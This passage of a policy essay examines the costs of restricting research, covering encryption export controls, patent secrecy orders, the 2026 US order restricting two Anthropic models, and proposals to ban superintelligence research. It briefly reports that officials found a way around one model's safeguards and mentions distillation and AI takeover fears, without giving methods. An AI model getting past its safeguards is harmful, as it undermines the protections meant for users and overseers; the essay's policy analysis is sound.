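Companies had reason to give high estimates of lost sales. But the committee also found that some were afraid to complain, and customers who expected a long wait for a licence might never approach an American company. A count of lost orders would miss those sales.

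### Effects on intelligence

The government aimed to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they could not stop it. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed its use worldwide to a "nontrivial" extent. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software such as word processors, so when the rules kept strong encryption out of American products, most foreign customers went without it. Licensing also gave officials detailed information about how American products worked, which foreign manufacturers would not have given them.

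The committee qualified this in two ways. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls did nothing to make their most sensitive messages readable. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so some of the low use abroad must have had other causes, such as a lack of interest in security. The committee thought that both the controls and these other causes mattered but could not separate their effects.

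Critics of the controls pointed to the number of foreign encryption products. In 1997 the company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 from 29 countries. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, and at least 167 of these products used strong encryption. The counts show that a determined buyer could get strong encryption from outside the United States. They are weak evidence of how many people used it, because most of the products were separate programs that users had to find and install themselves.

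Many of the foreign products were also badly designed. The committee read the brochures and manuals of several and found a British one that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a master password that the manufacturer supplied. But the committee had no reason to think that American programs of this type were any better.

The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually and thought that abolishing them at once would be unreasonable. Its conclusion seems sound. The controls probably preserved some intelligence for some years, mostly from people who would have used strong encryption if it had come with their computers but would not have looked for it. Outsiders cannot tell how valuable that intelligence was.

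### Weak keys in 2015

Web servers continued to support export-grade encryption long after the rules changed, so that old browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers in France and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher. An attacker who controlled part of the network between them could change the browser's request to specify export-grade RSA. The server then sent a 512-bit public key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could factor the key in about seven hours, using $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. Many servers used the same 512-bit key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it once and attack many connections.

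University of Michigan scans showed that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public website, were vulnerable when the researchers announced FREAK.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It forced servers to use an export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which relies on a large prime number known to both sides. The export version used 512-bit primes, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Logjam exploited a flaw in the rules for setting up a connection, so unlike FREAK, it did not need a faulty browser.

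These figures show how many servers were open to attack, but nobody has shown that criminals or spies used either method widely. Server operators were also partly to blame, since they could have disabled the weak options years earlier. Still, engineers added those options to satisfy the export rules, and the weak keys put American websites at risk as well as foreign ones.

### The relaxation of 2000

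In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that, with some exceptions, it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length and would not require key recovery. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. Companies could sell ordinary retail products to most of the world after a single government review. Anyone could post free source code online, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Exports to a few countries under American embargoes remained illegal.

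By then, software companies were lobbying hard for looser controls, five House committees had considered a bill to loosen them, and foreign encryption products were multiplying. The government had also lost the first appeal in *Bernstein*, and it avoided a final ruling against it by changing the rules before the rehearing. The commercial pressure was probably the most important, since the new rules largely satisfied industry while Bernstein still objected to them. Linux developers added encryption to the standard version within about three years after the change, which suggests that the old rules were a large part of why they had left it out.

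Companies can now export most encryption products without a licence, but many still have to send the Commerce Department a yearly list of them. Products such as powerful network equipment and code-breaking tools need a government review first, and some sales to foreign governments need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to email the Commerce Department and the NSA only if the code uses an unpublished cipher of their own. A student with a new cipher like Snuffle could therefore probably avoid this requirement by publishing the paper before the program.

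## Patent secrecy orders and the measured loss of later inventions

The evidence so far comes mostly from single cases and their participants. The effects of patent secrecy orders are easier to measure, because the US patent office has issued thousands of orders and later lifted many. Once an order ends and the office grants the patent, anyone can see when the inventor applied, the invention's field and which later patents cite it. Economists have used these records to compare secret inventions with similar ones that stayed public.

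### How often the patent office issues orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the patent office ordered secrecy for about one application in 25 during the Second World War. From 2005 to 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

The yearly number of new orders has since varied a lot. The office issued 45 in fiscal 2020 and 356 in fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navy and the air force requested most of the 2024 orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since, lists 102 for fiscal 2025, so the jump does not seem to have lasted. The office received about 475,000 applications that year, according to testimony by its director, Squires (2026), so it issued roughly one order for every 4,700 applications. Agencies lift few orders,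 so the total in force still grew, to 6,543.

### The wartime orders and their sudden end

In July 1940 Congress revived a First World War power to keep inventions secret. Patent examiners sent any application they thought bore on national defence to a special office, where reviewers from the armed services and other agencies read it. If any reviewer asked for secrecy, the patent office issued an order, and the inventor could not appeal. By the summer of 1945 it had issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In each of these three fields, more than half of the applications became secret in the peak year.

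On 30 August 1945 the Commissioner of Patents cancelled nearly all the orders, effective 30 November. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross, an economist at Duke University, found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979.

He measured follow-on work mainly by citations. A patent lists earlier patents that resemble it, so an invention that many later patents cite has probably led to more work. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, but this does not show that secrecy helped them, because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret.

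Gross therefore compared long and short periods of secrecy. Most orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for only months. For each year from 1940 to 1945, he measured the gap in citations between secret patents and others in the same field, then looked at how it changed. The officials' preference for important inventions should have affected every year about equally, so a change in the gap probably reflects the length of secrecy. This reasoning would fail if officials had become more selective during the war, but he found no sign that they had.

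Secrecy orders clearly delayed the publication of patents from 1940 and 1941, which took about two and a half years longer to reach the public than others in the same fields, roughly double the normal wait. Secret applications from 1944 and 1945 had no clear extra delay.

### Fewer citations, but only for some firms

The citation results depend on whether the patent's owner did research under contract for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency. Among owners without such contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to receive a citation than patents that officials had reviewed and left public, while secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, a difference of about 13 points. Since 86 per cent of these owners' patents received at least one citation, Gross describes this difference as a gain of nearly 15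 per cent from shorter secrecy.

He found no detectable effect for contractors' patents, or for all secret patents taken together. Contractors owned between 60 and 80 per cent of the secret patents, so the measured loss applies only to a minority of the inventions. He plausibly suggests that the orders may have restricted contractors less because they could get permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers and other trusted people. *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early draft, gave the 15 per cent as a finding about secret patents in general and said the effects were weaker for contractors. Readers who know only the summary may think the result is broader than it is.

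Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The difference faded at longer intervals. Secrecy therefore seems to have created what Gross calls a "missing generation" of follow-on inventions, after which inventors caught up with the work.

The patent office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the citation data miss any follow-on patents granted before then. He therefore also tracked words that were new to patent titles during the war. New words from secret patents of 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new words did, but this gap disappeared for words from 1943 and 1944. The pattern matches the citation results, but fewer than a hundred of the new words came from secret patents, so it adds only modest support.

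### Firms that left a field and products that stayed off the market

Gross also asked whether secrecy orders drove firms out of a field. He studied owners who had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one order there during the war. Owners whose wartime applications in the field had all become secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than owners with hardly any secret applications, after adjusting for their patenting in the early 1930s. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

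Small owners, with fewer than 20 patents before the war, account for much of this effect. For them the difference in the late 1940s was 67 points. He found no clear effect for large owners or for contractors.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut research, because large firms would be quicker than small ones to switch from patents to trade secrets, and large firms changed little. Alternatively, small firms may have left because the war had ended and the military no longer wanted their products. The contractors also lost wartime business but did not leave, which counts against this explanation, although they were probably better placed to win peacetime work.

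He tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by examining catalogues from Du Pont, which had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. He collected 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and looked for them in five Du Pont catalogues, from 1938 to the mid-1950s. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents typically appeared in a catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The test suggests that secrecy delayed sales by a few years, but it covers one company, and a competitor might have sold something that did the same job.

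### Whether secrecy hid the technology

Gross used the same method to find some evidence that the orders worked. He tracked new words from secret patents, including "radar" and "penicillin", in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, these words spread no faster than new words from public patents. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. In books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump.

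The secret inventions evidently stayed out of print, but the patent orders may be only part of the reason. Wartime classification and censorship covered many of the same subjects and eased at about the same time. More people would have written about radar and penicillin after the war anyway. A lack of public discussion also does not prove that an enemy knew nothing, since Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb without reading about it in patents or books.

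### A step back in the chain of inventions

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders from a more ordinary period. They found 2,542 patents from applications filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under a secrecy order at some point. They wanted to compare secrecy with normal publication, whereas Gross had compared longer with shorter secrecy.

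Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so the researchers counted citations to the earlier patents it had built on. If the invention had been public, other inventors might have developed it further and cited the same earlier patents. If secrecy stopped them, those patents should receive fewer citations.

Suppose an engineer applies in 1985 to patent a radar antenna, and the patent office keeps the application secret until 1991. The application cites patent A, an American antenna patent from 1978 with two citations so far. The economists first look for an ordinary 1985 application in the same field, handled by an examiner who has also dealt with secret ones, and find one that cites patent B. They keep B only if it is in the same field as A, dates from the same year, has an American owner and had exactly two citations by 1985, so that the two patents looked equally promising until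 then. They then count the new citations each patent receives from 1985 to 1991. If A receives two and B receives four, they treat the difference of two as the loss from secrecy.

The real matching was strict and discarded most of the data:

| Step | Secret side | Comparison side |
|---|---|---|
| Patents at the start, without foreign-owned secret ones | 2,121 | 123,618 |
| After matching by field and year | 1,941 | 46,291 |
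| Earlier patents that these cite | 16,146 | 410,377 |
| Earlier patents left after the second matching | 1,313 | 3,176 |
| Only those linked to orders of more than three years | 505 | 1,244 |

The last step excludes orders that probably made no difference. At that time the patent office did not publish applications before granting a patent, which usually took about two years, so a one-year order would often have ended before the invention could have become public.

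### The estimate of 40 per cent

During the secrecy period, the 505 patents linked to secret inventions received on average about 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison patents, after adjusting for other differences. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a fall of 41 per cent, relative to the average of 3.31 citations across both groups. Without the adjustment, patents linked to secret inventions averaged 2.33 citations and comparison patents 3.72, a difference of 37 per cent.

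The gap persisted after the orders ended. The estimated fall was 45 per cent over a period that also included the five years after publication. In those five years alone, the formerly secret patents gained an unadjusted average of about 1.3 citations each, compared with about 2.5 for the comparison patents. The economists call this a "lost generation" of inventions. Gross found that the loss eventually faded, but he followed citations for up to 25 years, so the two results may be compatible.

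The size of the estimate depends on the method. A model for count data gave falls of 29 per cent during secrecy and 33 per cent over the longer period. Counting later patents with similar wording instead of citations gave falls of about 24 and 28 per cent. Stricter matching, which left only 534 patents, gave 50 and 55 per cent. All of these estimates show a fall, but they vary too much to support a figure as precise as 40 per cent.

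If officials tended to choose inventions from lines of research that were about to decline, citations should have fallen even when secrecy was too brief to matter. The economists repeated the analysis for orders that lasted less than a year and found no significant fall. This makes it less likely that the officials' choice of inventions explains the whole result, but the check is not conclusive because short orders may have covered less sensitive inventions.

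They also found a clear fall in citations from owners more than 500 kilometres from the earlier patent's owner, but no clear fall from those closer. Engineers who worked nearby may have heard about the ideas in other ways or already been working on similar problems, while people far away probably depended more on publications. The economists could not tell how much of the loss came from the missing patent document and how much from the ban on talks, articles and exhibitions.

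### What the figures leave out

Sensitive inventions are unrepresentative of inventions in general. The government has not published its current criteria for secrecy orders, but most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders also fall on inventions the government helped develop. Many of those inventors would have had to keep their work secret even without an order. Losses from restricting a mainly civilian technology could be quite different.

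Both studies also leave out the inventions the government guarded most closely. Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents because the 1945 cancellation did not cover them and their owners typically waited almost 12 years for a patent. His results are therefore not direct evidence about nuclear research. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could study only orders that had ended, so their sample excludes inventions that are still secret.

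Citations are imperfect evidence of follow-on work. In the 1940s patent examiners probably chose nearly all of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier one. A citation may also be missing because the later invention was itself secret or because its owner chose not to patent it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested for this by counting only citations from fields in which their data showed no secrecy orders, and these fell too. Citations from companies without Pentagon research contracts also fell. The loss of later inventions therefore seems mostly real, though neither study can show what the inventors did instead. Some presumably did other useful work.

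The estimated 40 per cent loss applies to later patents that cite one of the earlier patents behind a secret invention, not to a whole field. Where the office issues few orders, the loss across the field must be much smaller. Gross notes that the fields with the most wartime orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests a limited overall effect, but he had no good comparison group for entire fields.

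The later study also excluded foreign citations from its main count, so the loss it measured is a loss to American inventors. It is fairly good evidence of how secrecy affected them, but almost no evidence of whether secrecy held back anyone abroad.

### From patents to scientific papers

Neither study measures academic research directly. Universities owned only about 0.2 per cent of the American patents with a recorded owner between 1920 and 1979. Making papers secret might cause a larger loss than making patents secret, because scientists rely more on published work than company engineers do. But the loss might be smaller in busy fields, where rediscovery is quick.

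*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) examines papers by scientists in China from 2018 to 2025, when the United States and other governments tightened their research security rules. The share with foreign co-authors fell in every field. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in subjects with obvious military uses, such as computer science, materials science and physics, but by 8 to 24 points in subjects such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If the security rules had caused most of the decline, the share should have fallen most in the sensitive subjects. Wagner thinks the main reason is that China's purely domestic research grew faster than its international work.

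Wagner also compared the titles and abstracts of several thousand computer science papers from before and after 2018. Authors in China used fewer security-related words in the later period, while authors worldwide used more. She suggests that researchers continued to collaborate but described their work more cautiously, though she calls these data preliminary.

Her study does not estimate the rules' effects, and they are not secrecy rules. Data on published papers also omit research that scientists kept secret or never began. But if authors do reword their papers to avoid attention, counts based on sensitive words will overstate how much research a restriction has stopped.

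## Controls on machine learning in 2025 and 2026

The US government has limited exports of the chips used for machine learning under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In 2025 and 2026 it also tried to control trained models, first by restricting exports of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and then by restricting access to two models that people could use only over the internet. Neither measure targeted scientific papers, but some current proposals would restrict research directly.

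### The model-weight rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of controlled technology and capped exports of chips to particular countries. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that an adversary who has a model's weights can run the model without restrictions, change it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competing system.

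The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Four months was too short to show how the rule would have affected research. Because of the withdrawal, the Commerce Department had no entry for weights on its list when it wanted to restrict two models a year later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

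On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two new versions of its Claude model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to DW, Fable 5 was open to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required a government licence before the company gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, but not permanent residents.

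Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said this was the only way to be sure of complying. Sorting users by nationality would have been hard, because people can lie online about who and where they are. The company's older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model.

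On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption included deemed exports, so foreigners at those organisations could use the model too. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the list included major American companies and government agencies. Everyone else had to wait until 30 June, when the government lifted the order.

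### The legal route

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Lutnick based his letter on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, and he did not explain in it how military intelligence might use the models. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

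On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick to justify the order. They asked whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the Act required, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

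Within the United States, the order depended on the deemed export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government had a better case for applying the rule to foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

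The deemed export rule does not cover the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is therefore hard to see why the rule should cover a model's answers just because users can extract its abilities through distillation, in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The government could have argued that it should, and Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories use distillation.

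Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised the further possibility that a model's individual answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers and found that each gave information that probably required an export licence in at least one category of military equipment. On this theory, the government could have restricted nearly every leading model, but Lutnick's letter named two models and did not specify a kind of answer.

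The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that online access to a model is not a release. The legal objections to the order look strong, at least for ordinary users inside the United States, but the government lifted it a week after the suit. The government had also changed its encryption rules before the courts finished with Bernstein's challenge.

### The disputed reasons

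The government did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards but had given the company only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. It believed that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

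Officials described the dispute differently. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites press reports that the head of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had passed along the finding, and that officials thought it proved a security risk. A senior official told *Politico* that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

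Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order had taken the best tools away from people who defend computer systems. They added that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind.

Outsiders had little evidence, since officials had not explained their technical findings and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The experts' comparison with other models is the best argument against the order, because restricting two models achieves little if others can do the same things. But the government may have had information the experts lacked. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that suitable safeguards were in place.

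### Effects on researchers

The order restricted the use of two models. It did not stop anyone from training a model, teaching a course or publishing a paper, including one about Fable 5. But scientists who were testing Fable 5 or using it as a tool could not run more experiments with it until access returned.

There is little evidence of harm to academic research. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it when "a foreign government" switched it off. The four members of Congress wrote that researchers had come to rely on such systems. Neither statement shows how many projects stopped or how much work they lost. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few academic projects can have depended on it, and researchers could go back to older models.

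A longer order would have caused universities more trouble. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that passed their questions on. Universities would have had to make the same checks for foreign students and staff. The exclusion for fundamental research might not have helped, since it does not always cover the technology that researchers use. The exclusion may also be shrinking. In March 2026 another law firm, Mayer Brown, warned in *Fundamental Research, National Security and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* that recent government actions suggested a narrower approach to projects or collaborators that officials consider risky.

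Many research universities already use "technology control plans", which can keep foreign researchers on projects that involve controlled technology. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt them too. Under such a plan, a laboratory screens its staff, trains them in the export rules and records who uses the technology. This would take time and reduce privacy somewhat, but it would exclude fewer people than a ban.

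### A draft treaty to restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task, because it believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

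They argue that limits on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. By one estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would therefore take fewer than 10^22, a hundredth as many, in a little over four years. Anyone could then train an equally capable model without approval. A single discovery could also suddenly reduce the computing needed. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

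The treaty would therefore restrict research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce. This includes better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and advances in designing and making AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary might be hard to draw, since a better way to train a model on medical scans might also work on text.

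Under the treaty, an international body would divide restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, and could later move the boundary between them. Governments would have to stop prohibited research in their own countries, and could not support it elsewhere by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The June order did not restrict teaching or publishing, but under the treaty a professor might break the rules by lecturing on prohibited research.

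Each country would set its own penalties, which Scher and colleagues think may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Officials from the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, so the checks could reach well beyond the companies.

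The hardware limits would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Many university computing centres would probably exceed that limit, including some used for permitted work.

The treaty's supporters accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the harm outside AI would be negligible, even if the restrictions within AI had to be fairly broad. Their precedents include deemed exports, the arms rules on cryptography, patent secrecy orders, and a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. They also cite the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, which they note the courts never settled after the *Progressive* case. They want the international body to decide day to day what is restricted, as American nuclear officials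 do, and to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted material.

### Checking what researchers do

Enforcing such a treaty would be difficult because some important AI research needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world, but testing whether a method works in a large model takes far more computing power and would be easier to detect.

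Scher therefore lists 28 possible measures, many of which involve watching people as well as machines. They include rewards for whistleblowers, secure workplaces where nobody may bring a personal phone, and interviews with researchers. AI systems could also screen an organisation's code and documents for banned research. He leaves open what research governments should ban, so he proposes no exemptions. He expects penalties could include prison. His informal estimate, which he calls speculative, is that a ban would cut work on advancing the most capable models to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

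Two of the measures would affect academic publishing directly. Researchers whom officials considered high-risk, because of their skills or because their permitted work resembled banned work, would have to submit their plans before starting a project and their results before publishing. The international agreement would make this prepublication review compulsory, whereas the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was voluntary. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the law on patent secrecy orders as precedents for it.

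Officials would have to review more than finished papers, because computer scientists sometimes post their code publicly while they are still writing it. Scher says this practice would have to change for high-risk work. He hopes that automated checks could make reviews much faster than those of the ethics boards that approve medical studies. But he admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. The NSA's reviewers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they missed the importance of Rivest's grant proposal.

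Scher warns that governments might use these powers for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly. He does not estimate the size of that damage. His proposals would work less well if AI systems did most AI research, because copies of a small model are harder to find than human experts.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

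On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

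The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit, and few university groups could afford to train a model that large.

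Another part of the bill could affect more researchers by banning anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, starting with the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). A university might therefore break the law just by keeping a copy of the weights of a model with one of these traits.

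The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill and argues that it would outlaw the leading models already in use. The magazine bases this on the sponsors' statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court might have to decide whether that counts as greatly accelerating research.

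People who broke the law intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary cites no other nuclear precedent and none from cryptography.

The summary mentions no exemption for academic research, though a short summary might leave one out. It describes limits on developing and deploying AI systems but does not mention a ban on papers or teaching. Under the bill, a theorist might still be free to publish a new training method, even if nobody could lawfully use it to build a more powerful model. The draft treaty would also ban publishing the method. The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence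 and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. It had not become law by early December. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and said that it might attract some Republicans. The September bill uses that term only once and does not define it. A narrower law would need to define the term, and the definition would determine whether the law covered university research on automating science.

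## What the cases suggest restricting machine learning research would cost

The restrictions on nuclear, fusion and cryptography research differed most in how much they covered and how many people they shut out.

| Case | What the restriction covered | Who could go on working | How long it lasted | Main loss | Whether it met its security aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor physics | Nearly everything about reactors, including basic measurements | Government laboratories and, from 1951, a few company teams | 1946 to the mid-1950s | Repeated measurements abroad and lost trade in isotopes | Hardly against the Soviet Union, perhaps against smaller countries |
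| Magnetic fusion | The whole field | Secret programmes in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1951 to 1958 | Three countries studied the same unstable design separately | Little to protect, since all three had similar ideas |
| Laser fusion | Most work on compressing fuel, later mainly indirect drive | Weapons laboratories and one company | 1964 to 1993 | Repeated work abroad and few outside critics | Not against the Soviet Union, perhaps against countries without a hydrogen bomb |
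| Gas centrifuges | Most of the technology | Government contractors with clearances | Since 1960 | American universities largely shut out | Probably some years of delay, until Khan's theft |
| *The Progressive* | One article and related letters | Almost everyone | Six months in 1979 | Legal costs and some caution among physicists | No, because the lawsuit confirmed the article |
| Cryptography papers | Papers that authors chose to submit, and a few patent applications | Almost everyone | Late 1970s to about 1990 | Short delays and at least one withheld paper | Unclear, though most of the feared damage did not occur |
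| Encryption exports | Software that kept messages secret | Anyone who did not send programs abroad | Until 2000 | Weaker software, and free projects without American help | Partly, for some years |
| Wartime patents | About 11,200 inventions | The inventors and, in many cases, military partners | Up to five years, ending in 1945 | Fewer later inventions, and firms that left their fields | The inventions stayed out of print, but what enemies knew is unclear |

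Reactor physics and indirect-drive laser fusion seem to have lost the most. In both, the rules covered a whole approach and kept most university physicists from working on it. Academic cryptography lost little, and almost everyone in the field could keep working. These eight cases cannot prove that excluding researchers caused the losses, because the restrictions also differed in how long they lasted and how much government money came with them.

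### Problems that recurred

Unclear rules discouraged lawful work, most visibly on free software such as Kerberos and FreeS/WAN. An effect on published science is harder to find, so such rules may harm shared software and companies more than papers.

Foreign groups also rediscovered much of what the United States withheld, including Rudakov's indirect-drive pellet and the cross section that Popovic measured in Norway. They seem to have been quickest when several groups were already working on the same problem. Other secrets lasted longer, such as differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA kept to themselves for about 16 years.

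Some losses continued after the rules ended. In the late 1950s, firms whose wartime inventions in a field had all been made secret were still much less likely to patent in that field. Some web servers still accepted weak, export-grade keys in 2015.

### How much other science uses machine learning

How much a restriction would harm other sciences depends on how many of them use machine learning. Published counts vary widely because researchers define use differently. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, the natural sciences produced about 80,150 AI-related papers in 2025, or 6.8 per cent of their output. The share was highest in Earth science, at 8.8 per cent, and lowest in the physical sciences, at 5.8 per cent. In 2010 it was below 1 per cent in every field.

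*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting only papers that used or adapted a foundation model and leaving out those that merely mentioned one. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and others then adapt it to many tasks. Papers that met this test made up 1.5 per cent of all publications in 2024. The share was 38 per cent in linguistics, 19 per cent in computer science and 4.3 per cent in engineering. The true shares may be higher, because the method misses researchers who use a model without citing it.

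Scientists mostly use small, old models. Nearly three-quarters of the foundation models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, while nearly three-quarters of those that developers built that year had more. On average, the models were at least three years older than the papers that used them, and in physics the gap was six years. Scientists had adopted models with more than 100 billion weights fewer than 10,000 times in all.

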